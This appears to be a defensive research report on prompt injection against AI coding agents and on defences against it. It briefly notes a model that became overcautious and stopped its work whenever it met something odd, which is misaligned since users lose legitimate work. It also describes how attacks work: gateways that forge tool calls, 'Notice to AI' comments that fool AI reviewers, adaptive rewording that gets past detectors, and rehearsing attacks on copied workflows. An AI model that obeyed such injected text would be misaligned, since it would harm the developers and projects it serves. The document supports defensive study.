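| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% |

All four reviewer models did worse when the gateway rewrote the text to match the action than when it simply replaced the answer. None of them examined calls that edited existing files, so those attacks got through.

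The defences also disrupted normal work. Of the calls the allowlist blocked, 30–44% were harmless. This share was lowest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 9–14%, and about half for Kimi in most of the tests. A developer who keeps seeing harmless commands blocked is likely to turn the defence off.

These checks are still worth having against crude attacks, but they only flag actions that look dangerous and cannot verify that a command came from the model. The simplest protection is to connect directly to the provider where possible. A developer who has to use an unknown gateway should at least approve commands by hand and keep credentials out of anything the agent reads. Running the agent in an isolated environment limits the damage from a forged command, but the gateway can still read whatever the agent sends.

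### When a trusted gateway is taken over

A company can avoid resellers by running its own gateway, often with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. But the gateway still holds the company's provider keys and has access to every developer's traffic, which makes it an attractive target.

In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Fu and colleagues report that these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Crosley, Liu and colleagues describe the attack as dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. Crosley's own sources instead trace it to a publishing token stolen in an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner.

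The reported harm was theft, but an attacker who controls the gateway's software could also rewrite tool calls for everyone who uses it. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the case as an example of that larger danger. Developers who had carefully chosen a reputable gateway would have been as exposed as those who bought access from a stranger.

An attacker can sometimes exploit a gateway without replacing its software. A LiteLLM flaw published in August 2026, CVE-2026-84377, let any user with a valid login make the gateway send its own provider keys to a server they chose. LiteLLM checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check skipped nested parts of the request. A contractor with limited access to the gateway could therefore have obtained keys that also worked outside it.

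LiteLLM released fixes before it disclosed the flaw. But a stolen key still works after the update, so Crosley advises companies to replace their provider keys if anyone they don't fully trust could log in while the gateway was vulnerable.

### Answers signed by the provider

A provider could let the client detect changes by signing each answer. Email already has a similar system, DKIM, which lets a receiving server check that a message came from the stated domain even after other servers have passed it on. Luo and colleagues designed a version for coding agents that adds a small helper program beside the agent and a signing component beside the model:

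1. The helper signs the agent's request and sends it through the gateway.
2. The signing component checks the request and passes it to the model.
3. When the model answers, the component reduces the answer to the parts that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped.
4. The component signs a short record of the request and the reduced answer.
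5. The helper makes the same record from what it sent and received. If the two differ, it rejects the answer before the agent acts.

The signed record is b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩, where s and t identify the session and turn, q is the request, and c is the set of tool calls. The function κ reduces q and c to their essential parts, and H turns each result into a short fingerprint that changes if those parts change. Including s and t stops a gateway from reusing an old answer.

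The reduction is necessary because honest gateways often change a message's layout, for example by reordering its fields. If the signature covered the exact characters, the helper would reject those messages too. The gateway could also delete the signature, so the helper has to know in advance that the provider signs its answers. The helper gets this information and the provider's public key either directly from the provider's website or as part of its own installation.

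A valid signature proves that the provider's model produced these tool calls in reply to this request, but not that the calls are safe. If a malicious issue misleads the model, the provider will still sign the harmful call. The signature also doesn't cover the explanatory text, so a gateway could still alter advice that the developer acts on.

Including the request in the signed record closes another gap. As Crosley describes their proposal, Liu and colleagues would sign the model's name, the tool call, the reason for stopping and a one-time number from the client, but not the request. A gateway could presumably add an instruction to the system prompt, let the model answer it, and deliver a harmful tool call with a genuine signature.

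Signing alone does not protect privacy, because the gateway can copy a secret before the provider sees the request. Luo and colleagues add an optional layer that encrypts the messages but leaves the model's name readable so the gateway can still route them.

In the researchers' tests, the system rejected every altered answer, accepted every unaltered one, and added 0.0167% to the response time. They ran the signing component themselves, so the overhead at a large provider's scale is unknown. Some gateways change requests for good reasons, such as adding a company's own instructions, and those changes would presumably fail the check.

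The larger obstacle is that signing requires providers to take part. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls in April 2026, and Crosley said in October that providers had yet to offer signing.

### Gateways that their operators cannot read

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that doesn't need the model provider's cooperation. It handles messages inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's owner. The client's TLS connection ends inside the enclave, so the gateway's operator sees only encrypted data.

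To show the client which program is running in the enclave, the hardware produces a signed statement containing the program's fingerprint, a process called attestation. A helper on the developer's machine compares this fingerprint with that of a published version that the developer or an auditor has checked, and sends the request only if the two match. The program then passes the request unchanged to one of a fixed list of providers and returns the answer unchanged.

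Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is trustworthy. To make that check practical, the researchers kept the message-handling code to 851 lines. They also planted ten violations of the design's rules in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. One agent found all ten and the other found eight, so an automated audit could still miss something serious.

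The operator still chooses accounts and sends bills, and can see the length and timing of messages and the number of tokens. The design also depends on the hardware working as promised, and does not cover attacks that extract data from an enclave physically or by observing the processor's behaviour.

The researchers' prototype ran on Amazon's enclave service and blocked all the kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, including the copying of credentials. It added about six milliseconds to each request, which a developer would not notice next to the time the model takes. The bigger drawback is that the gateway must pass requests on unchanged, so it cannot edit them or translate between companies' message formats.

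Some attested gateways already exist, but Xie and colleagues say these either check the enclave only after the client has sent its request or attest a service that is harder to audit because it is larger or changes messages. Any gateway operator could adopt the stricter design without waiting for OpenAI or Anthropic, but operators who profit from substituting models or selling stolen credentials have no reason to. The design therefore mainly helps honest operators prove their honesty. It would also make padded bills easier to spot, because the provider's token count would reach the developer unchanged.

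## Can models and filters be made to ignore injected instructions?

The makers of an assistant can remove injected text before the model reads it, try to detect it, or train the model not to follow it. All three defenses apply only up to the point where the model answers, so they would not detect a malicious gateway that changes the answer afterwards.

### Removing text that people cannot see

The simplest way to clean an issue is to delete whatever the platform's page doesn't display, such as HTML comments and invisible characters. The maintainer and the agent then read the same text, and an attacker has to put instructions where the maintainer might notice them. This method doesn't require classifying the hidden text as hostile or harmless. When Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks, all of which used HTML comments, none worked after this step.

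An agent would usually lose little if hidden text were removed from what it reads. About 3.4% of the issues, pull requests and comments in the census contained hidden text after the researchers excluded routine bot markers. Most of it was notes to human editors, commented-out text, or markers left by tools.

Some products clean their input. GitHub removed HTML comments from issues before passing the issues to Copilot's cloud agent, and its MCP server has cleaned content by default since December 2025. But Microsoft's server for Azure DevOps still passed an HTML comment to the agent in July 2026.

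Cleaning has to follow the platform's display rules closely. GitHub displays HTML comments inside code blocks, so deleting them there could damage the code sample in a bug report. Deleting too little leaves markup that attackers can exploit, such as the image markup that Trail of Bits used against Copilot.

Cleaning the input leaves visible text unchanged, so it would not have stopped the issue title that Cline's triage agent followed or the file name that misled Copilot in Tenable's test.

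Comments in source code are also visible, but few people read every line of a long file. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) tested how comments addressed to AI affect models that look for malicious programs. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and had found some that contained messages to its AI reviewers. Its researchers added "Notice to AI" comments, designed to make a script seem harmless, to 100 malicious or abusive scripts and tested seven models. Adding 20 comments reduced the most vulnerable model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. More than 1,000 comments made some models suspicious again.

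Across all seven models, detection fell to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file. File size may explain part of that drop, because the models caught only 12–18% of malicious scripts larger than 3 megabytes, regardless of what the comments contained. A security scanner could delete comments before the model reads a script, since they don't affect what the program does, but a coding agent needs them to understand the code it is changing.

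Removing hidden comments would also disrupt projects whose agents use them to coordinate. If one agent could no longer see that another had claimed a task, both might do the same work. A platform could keep hidden comments written by accounts with write access and delete the rest, which would also block an outsider's forged approval. The projects could also make their comments visible.

### Screening for injections

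A detector is a separate classifier, often a language model, that looks for injections. It can scan an issue before the agent reads it and withhold anything suspicious, or it can check what the agent is about to do. A detector that scans the issue can judge only the wording, while one that checks actions might flag that an agent asked to label bug reports is trying to send an access token somewhere. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) describes a defence called Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's goal.

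Detectors tend to do well until an attacker adapts to them. An adaptive attacker tries an injection, sees whether the detector flags it, and keeps changing the text until it gets through. Software can automate this with random search or reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Maloyan and Namiot compare the share of attacks that got past six detectors before and after attackers adapted:

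| Detector | Reported share of attacks missed | Share missed after the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Under 5% | 93% |
| PromptGuard | Under 3% | 91% |
| PIGuard | Under 5% | 89% |
| TaskTracker | Under 8% | 85% |
| Instruction detection | Under 12% | 82% |
| Model Armor | Under 10% | 78% |

These figures are second-hand, from tests by Nasr and colleagues, and they don't separate coding tasks from others. The review also gives the number of defences it analysed as both 18 and 12. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the size of the gap.

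In a more recent coding test reported by VentureBeat, an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts. Turning on Anthropic's safeguards lowered the rate to 2.09%, a reduction of about 70%.

False alarms are also a problem when attacks are as rare as they were in the census, which produced 31 false alarms for every attack it correctly reported. At that rarity, even PromptArmor, a detector for which Maloyan and Namiot cite a false-alarm rate below 1%, could raise thousands of false alarms for each real attack.

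A filter can also cause harm when it correctly detects an injection. PromptGuard discards the whole document it flags, including the information the agent needed. In one test described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), an agent protected this way finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time while under attack. On GitHub, a stranger could keep a triage agent from reading someone else's bug report by adding an obvious injection to it. Removing only the suspicious passage would avoid this, but the detector would have to find exactly where the passage begins and ends.

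### Training the model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks the system prompt first, the user's request second and text from tools last. The model is trained on conflicting instructions from different sources and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. If a bug report contains an instruction to label every issue "question", the triage agent's model should treat that instruction as part of the report and still choose labels as the workflow specifies.

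The client can help models recognise injected instructions by labelling where each text came from. Han tested attacks that reached an agent through other agents' messages, tools and the agent's own memory, and found that labelling untrusted content made models markedly better at recognising the attacks. Spotlighting also marks outside text, but one message at a time, whereas Han's labels cover everything that arrives by a particular route. Labelling by route would make it harder to overlook a single tool, as Microsoft did with pull request descriptions in Azure DevOps.

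Training a model to resist injected instructions also requires example attacks. OpenAI generates them with GPT-Red, an internal model that tries an attack, uses another model's response to adjust and tries again. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI trains GPT-Red and the defending models together. GPT-Red receives a reward when an attack works, and the defenders receive one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. If the defenders were rewarded only for resisting attacks, they could learn to stop working whenever they encounter something odd, as Claude Opus 5.5 often did in the replay.

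More attacks don't necessarily make better training material. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared two automated attack tools on a small model, Qwen3-4B, using 560 practice tasks. They then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested it with three kinds of attack it had not seen:

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
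| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijackings after retraining, worst of the three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Simple attacks had already beaten the original model on all 40 test tasks, so these rates are much higher than an average user would see. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the team's other three comparisons. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition. Once a tool found a trick that worked, such as claiming the user's task was already complete, it kept rewording that trick. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may still be vulnerable to another.

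The team's own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks after the training than before (64.95% versus 61.86%), so the training did not make it overcautious.

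### What the latest tests measured

AI companies publish their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system prompt. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the same direct score for the related model GPT-6 Sol, but only 97.13% for indirect attacks. The lower score is the relevant one for an agent on a code-hosting platform, which mostly faces indirect attacks.

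OpenAI's tests use GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra. A good score might partly reflect familiarity with that attacker, so the company also had Gray Swan test the model. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has results on Gray Swan's benchmark too. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes them. "IPI" in this table is short for indirect prompt injection:

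| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, attacks from GPT-Red | 0.21% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, attacks from GPT-Red | 2.87% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Gray Swan IPI, in OpenAI's card | Not given | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan IPI, in OpenAI's card | Not given | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan IPI, quoted by Schneier | 0.2% | 2.0% |
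| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan IPI, quoted by Schneier | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan IPI, quoted by Schneier | Not given | 20.0% |

The benchmark in OpenAI's card consists of 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held by April 2026, and covers coding, computer use and tool use. Those attacks predate Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it, and an attacker who studied Astra might do better. As a rough comparison, Opus 4.8 failed on 0.5% of single attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark but on 7.03% against the adaptive tool in a coding environment, although the tasks also differed.

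The table lists two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% and 27.0%, on nominally the same benchmark. The two tests probably used different attacks or settings, so scores of 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Opus 5 are not good evidence that Astra is about four times as vulnerable. Comparisons within one set of results are more reliable, and both companies' models improved considerably within a few months.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Luna had a failure rate of 2.94%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, Luna and Terra were less robust than Sol, and in the replay of attacks from GitHub, Luna was the only model that followed any of the injected instructions.

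Late in 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models from many companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to injection. Attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A project that runs its own model to save money or keep its code private may therefore lose most of this resistance.

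Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, which makes them more independent than a system card. But it has close ties to the companies it tests. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's model came last on injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues' (2026) paper on a large public injection competition has authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes.

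Good test scores also go out of date. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, warns that attackers have begun to use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Coding agents routinely read text that looks like this.

### From one attempt to 200

A small success rate per attempt can become a large one when the attacker keeps trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that one result tells us nothing about the next. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is:

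1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.5% of success, as for Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. For 15 attempts the formula gives 7.2%, slightly more than the 5.5% Gray Swan measured.

Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. In 2025, Gray Swan found that strong attacks had a 4.7% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100.

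Real attempts are not independent, partly because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeed 5% of the time in one tenth of situations and never in the rest, the average is still 0.5%, but even after 200 attempts the attacker succeeds in only about 10% of situations. Attempts that repeat one trick in different words also tend to fail together.

An attacker who sees which wording came closest to working can improve on it, so the hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. Ye and colleagues showed in an experiment how much the framing of a command can matter.

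A model's resistance to injection also depends on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%.

An attacker on GitHub doesn't have to post 200 hostile issues in the target repository, where they would attract attention. A public project's workflow file is also public, and it often shows the agent's instructions, tools and model. Anyone can copy it to their own repository and practise there, as Khan did with Cline's workflow. An attacker who did the same might need only one attempt on the real project.

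### Whether a low success rate is enough

One reason for optimism is that attackers may find it easier to steal a maintainer's password than to spend weeks on an injection that fails at the next model update. The attacks in the census were crude enough that four of the five models tested obeyed none of them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

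Training could therefore make most attacks on ordinary projects a waste of time, but improvements may not last. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its newer GPT-6.2 models had become worse in some respects at resisting jailbreaks. Jailbreaking is a different problem from injection, but training has to deal with both.

An attacker who doesn't need to compromise a particular project can also try many. At a success rate of 0.2%, someone who posted one injection to each of 1,000 projects would expect about two successes. Posting in bulk is quick, as the 43-minute burst of malicious issues and comments on GitHub in September 2026 showed. If the projects all used the same model and similar workflows, an injection that worked on one might also work on many of the others.

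Those who consider probabilistic defences inadequate also point out that nobody can show the failure rate is zero. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Maloyan and Namiot want limits built into the system around the model, because most of the defences they reviewed stopped less than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks. Even a defence that stopped every attack in 129 scenarios could have a true failure rate of about 2.3%, if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet.

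Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different agents. If the triage agent obeys one hostile report in 500, a maintainer has to correct a few labels. But one successful injection against a job that holds the password for publishing releases could put malware on every user's machine, so giving the agent access to that password is unsafe even with a better model.

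## How can platforms limit what a misled assistant can do?

Since no filter or model stops every injection, a platform also has to limit what an agent can do when an injection succeeds. It can withhold a credential, block a connection, ignore input from strangers, or hold back the agent's changes until something else has checked them. Nearly all of these limits also remove something the agent could have used for legitimate work.

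### Protections in the workflow file

Maintainers can add some protections themselves by editing the file that defines the workflow. Isbarov and colleagues measured what several of these protections cost an agent that reviews pull requests. They ran nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks against each version of the workflows, five times each:

| Protection | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
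|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Leave no GitHub token in the working copy | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown protections together | 2 | 4 |
| Those three plus the trusted-author rule | 0 | 3 |

Keeping the token out of the working copy takes one line and did not stop the agent from completing any of the five tasks. The researchers recommend this change for every project that uses GitHub's standard checkout tool, with or without an AI agent. It doesn't protect the key for the model service, which the agent's program holds. Removing the agent's access to the command line stopped the tested thefts of both credentials, but the agent could no longer finish a task that needed a command.

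Neither change helped against the four attacks that made the reviewer overlook a planted flaw, because in those attacks the agent ran no commands and only had to leave the flaw out of its review. Removing Markdown files stopped the attacks that relied on rule files such as CLAUDE.md, but a reviewer also needs Markdown files to check a project's documentation. Attackers might also switch to other formats, such as the TOML files from which Gemini CLI loads custom commands, though the researchers did not test that route.

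The trusted-author rule scored perfectly because every attack in the test came from an outsider. The rule refuses outsiders an automated review, but it does nothing about a harmful rule file that the maintainers have already accepted. Stopping the agent from merging had no effect on the nine attacks, since the agent could still reveal a credential or write a misleading review. A maintainer who relied on that review might merge the flawed code by hand.

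### Keeping credentials away from the agent

In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, all the programs share one machine and can read the credentials stored there. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how Agentic Workflows separates the agent from credentials. The agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment on the machine. It sends its model requests to a proxy in another container, which adds the API key and forwards them. A third container holds the credentials for MCP tools.

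A misled agent can still use the model and the tools, but it can't post a key it never received. The attack that recovered Gemini's key from the program that started the command should therefore fail.

This design made it harder to give the agent the compilers and scripts that coding requires. GitHub solved this by giving the agent a read-only view of the machine's whole file system, with empty folders covering selected parts. The agent can use whatever software the job has installed, but the protection depends on covering every folder that contains a secret.

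Copilot cloud agent is limited to one repository, which would have prevented the GitLost leak. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, as it stood in February 2026, the agent also received only the secrets that someone had added to a separate environment for Copilot, not the project's ordinary Actions secrets.

In March 2026 GitHub (2026) announced a plan to narrow access to secrets across Actions. Until then, a secret belonged to a whole repository or organisation. Under the plan, maintainers can tie a secret to a particular branch, environment or workflow, and a modified or unexpected workflow doesn't receive it. This would have kept secrets from the workflow that Copilot wrote in Adnan Khan's attack, if the maintainers had tied those secrets to other workflows. The plan also separates the right to change code from the right to manage secrets.

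GitHub aimed to preview scoped secrets within three to six months and release them fully at six months, which would be late September 2026. Those dates were targets, so maintainers should check that the feature is available and switched on before relying on it.

### Sandboxes and firewalls

A sandbox limits the files and connections that a program can use, whatever the program tries to do. GitHub and GitLab recommend running editor agents in a development container, so that a harmful command reaches the container's files instead of the whole computer. GitHub says that setting one up in VS Code takes a single configuration file.

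In September 2026 GitHub began previewing a sandbox for the Copilot desktop app. Developers choose which folders, networks and credentials the agent's tools can use in each project, according to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*. If the operating system can't enforce those rules, the command fails instead of running unprotected. On Linux, the sandbox can't separately block the local network for commands and local MCP servers, so a misled agent might still reach other machines in the office. Changes to the rules apply only after the session restarts.

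Copilot cloud agent has a firewall that is on by default. In its July 2026 documentation, GitHub lists the addresses the agent may contact, including the package registries for the main programming languages. The agent needs these registries to install a project's dependencies, but attackers can publish packages there too. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a reviewer learns of an attempt that the code might not reveal.

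The firewall covers only commands that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the agent's environment. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to set the firewall's rules for a whole organisation (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, though, the rules are still set separately for each repository.

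The March plan includes a stronger firewall for all jobs on GitHub's own Actions machines, which could previously connect to any address. The firewall runs outside the virtual machine, so an attacker who takes full control of the machine can't switch it off. Administrators can record a job's connections before deciding which to allow. GitHub planned a preview six to nine months after the announcement, between late September and late December 2026.

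A firewall can't stop a leak through GitHub itself, so the platform needs a separate check on what the agent writes there.

### Checking the agent's changes

An agent in Agentic Workflows has no permission to change anything on GitHub. It proposes changes, which the system stores until the agent has finished. Ordinary programs then check each proposal against the maintainer's list of permitted actions. They also enforce limits, such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted web addresses. A separate job with its own permissions applies whatever passes.

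According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, another job checks the proposals for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. This job uses a language model, so it can make the same mistakes as other detectors. The ordinary programs are more predictable, but GitLost showed that they work well only when the permitted output is narrower than a free-text comment.

GitHub also records the agent's network activity, model requests and tool calls. These records can help a maintainer work out which credentials to replace after a leak. The default protections don't cover everything a maintainer might add, and GitHub says custom steps and integrations need a separate review.

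A coding agent can't be limited to a short list of outputs, because it has to write new code. Copilot cloud agent instead puts its work on a single branch and opens a draft pull request. As of June 2026, according to GitHub, the agent could not mark the draft as ready, approve it or merge it. The person who requested the change couldn't approve it either, so in a project that requires approvals, someone else had to approve it.

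Copilot also checks the code it writes for security flaws and exposed secrets, and looks up new dependencies in a database of known malware and vulnerabilities. The database check might well have missed the doctored copy of a genuine package used in Trail of Bits' attack.

### Deciding whose text starts the agent

Only people with write access to a repository can start Copilot cloud agent, and GitHub says that the agent never receives comments from anyone else. But when a maintainer assigns Copilot an issue written by someone without write access, the agent receives the issue's description, except for any hidden text that GitHub has filtered out.

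Copilot can also run as an automation, without a person starting each task. By default, automations ignore events caused by people without write access, but the maintainer can change this. The automation's creator also selects its tools and can leave out any that the task doesn't require.

Agentic Workflows has a similar default. In February 2026, GitHub's *Security Best Practices* said that these workflows ignored pull requests from forks unless a maintainer allowed them. The software recognises a fork by its repository's permanent number, so renaming the fork doesn't help an attacker. This default keeps a stranger's rule file away from the review agent, but it also means strangers' pull requests get no automatic review.

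Under the March plan, an organisation can set such rules for all its repositories at once. It can limit who starts workflows, or ban the privileged trigger that gives jobs access to secrets when a stranger opens a pull request. A trial mode lets jobs run and reports which ones a rule would have stopped. That should help large organisations, where an administrator may not know which old workflows still depend on the trigger.

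Like lockdown mode, these rules don't suit an agent whose purpose is to answer strangers.

### How GitLab compares its environments

GitLab's documentation from June 2026 compares the places where its agents run. A "flow" is GitLab's name for an automated agent job, and a top-level group usually holds all of an organisation's projects:

| | Flow on GitLab's job system | Chat on the website | Agent in the editor |
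|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | What the user can open within one top-level group | Everything the user can open | The same, plus the local working directory |
| Ways out | Writing to projects in that group | Writing to any project the user can | The same, plus any internet connection |
| Outsiders' text | Public projects, even outside the group | Public projects | Public projects and the internet |
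| Main protection | Sandbox, restricted access and limited tools | The user's approval | The user's approval |

GitLab concludes that the protections around flows break the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and unsupervised action. It says the other two environments have all three unless someone strictly limits the agent's tools.

The conclusion about flows seems too strong. In one of GitLab's own examples, a flow reads an access token from its environment and posts it as a comment on a public merge request. The sandbox blocks connections to an attacker's server, but posting a comment in a public project doesn't require one. The outcome depends on which tools each flow's definition includes, and GitLab recommends leaving the command-line tool out of a code-review agent.

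GitLab also scans prompts for injection in all three environments. By default, GitLab.com only records what the scan detects, so a group's owner has to turn on blocking.

### Separating reading from acting

A single agent that reads a stranger's text and also acts on the platform can carry out the stranger's instructions directly. GitLab recommends dividing the work between two agents:

1. A reader agent opens the merge request. It can read and search files but can't post or change anything.
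2. The reader writes an analysis of the code.
3. A writer agent receives the analysis and posts it as a review. Posting comments is the only thing it can do.

If the merge request includes an instruction to delete an issue, the reader may be misled by it but has no tool for deleting issues. GitLab says the writer can't carry out the attacker's instructions because it never receives the original text. GitLab accepts that an injection might still spoil the analysis.

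The separation between reader and writer is incomplete because the reader's analysis is free text. A misled reader could copy an instruction into it, or the contents of a private file, which the writer would then post as part of the review. A reader told to overlook a flaw will also produce an analysis that omits it, and the writer will publish that analysis.

GitLab's sample prompt for the writer also has a space for "merge request details". If a developer put the description there, the attacker's text would still reach the writer.

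The division works better when the reader can return only a fixed kind of answer. For example, a reader that sorts bug reports could return a number from one to seven, which an ordinary program could turn into a label. An attacker could still make the reader choose the wrong number but couldn't pass on a sentence. This restriction would not suit code review, which needs sentences.

Platforms can also track where information came from. Suppose an agent reads a private README and then tries to comment on a public issue. Software outside the model could mark the agent's session as containing private data and block the comment, regardless of its content. The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so clever wording wouldn't help an attacker get around it.

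In March 2026, GitHub said it would add controls of this type to Agentic Workflows. They would depend on whether content is public or private and on its author's role. GitHub has also experimented with two-model designs and information tracking for VS Code.

Tracking can be too restrictive for ordinary work. Once a model has read a private file, software can't reliably tell which of its later sentences draw on that file, so the safe rule is to treat them all as private. An agent that had read a private style guide then couldn't answer a public question about the weather. Developers could avoid this by starting a new session for each task, but the agent would lose the information it had gathered.

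### A triage workflow with fewer privileges

In the version of Anthropic's sample issue-triage workflow that Isbarov and colleagues tested, anyone could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run any command, and the job left a GitHub token in its working copy of the project. The researchers' attacks failed, but the workflow would have done little to restrain a model that complied with them. Cline's triage agent had similarly broad access before the unauthorised release.

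A safer version of the sample could look like this:

| Before | After | Attack this stops | Work the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any command | A tool that reads the new issue | Installing an attacker's package or tampering with the cache | Running a reporter's example to reproduce a bug |
| A token in the working copy | No working copy | Copying the token into a comment | Looking for the cause in the code |
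| The model key in the same job | The key in a separate proxy | Copying the key into a comment | None |
| Whatever the job's token allows | Read access to one repository | Listing or copying other repositories | Checking whether a related project has the same bug |
| Open internet access | A connection to the proxy only | Sending data to an attacker's server | Opening links in the report |
| Any change the token allows | One of seven labels, on the new issue only | Closing issues, relabelling other people's reports, posting false replies | Explaining its choice, closing duplicates, sorting old issues |

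The stranger can still start this agent and mislead it, but the result would be a wrong label on the stranger's own report, which a maintainer can correct in seconds.

The label could in theory carry stolen data, as the sequence of images did in CamoLeak, but very slowly. The agent picks one of seven labels or none, so it has eight possible answers and can leak at most three bits per issue. Leaking a 128-bit key would therefore take at least 43 issues. In the new version, the agent also has no key to leak.

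An attacker could still run up the owner's bill. GitHub says Agentic Workflows lets maintainers set a budget for each run, but an attacker can trigger more runs by opening more issues. Rejecting overly long issues before the model starts would reduce the owner's cost per attempt, but it would also block legitimate reports with long error logs.

People who report bugs may notice the loss of the explanatory comment most. Maintainers could write a standard reply for each label and let an ordinary program post it. Reproducing bugs is more valuable and harder to replace. After reading a report, a maintainer could start a second agent to reproduce the bug in a sandbox without credentials or internet access. A person would have to handle the bugs that need a network connection to reproduce.

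### When people stop reading approval prompts

Approval prompts protect developers only if people keep reading what they approve.

The evidence for approval fatigue is mostly indirect. In the decoy gateway study, most Codex sessions were running commands without approval, but the study doesn't show why. Some developers may have been tired of approval prompts, while others may have been running automatic jobs with nobody present. The study also doesn't show how carefully developers read the prompts they kept.

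Even users who read approval prompts carefully can be misled, because a prompt can name the wrong file, as Claude Code's did in Wiz's test. Besides asking for approval less often, a client should show the real file or address that an action will affect.

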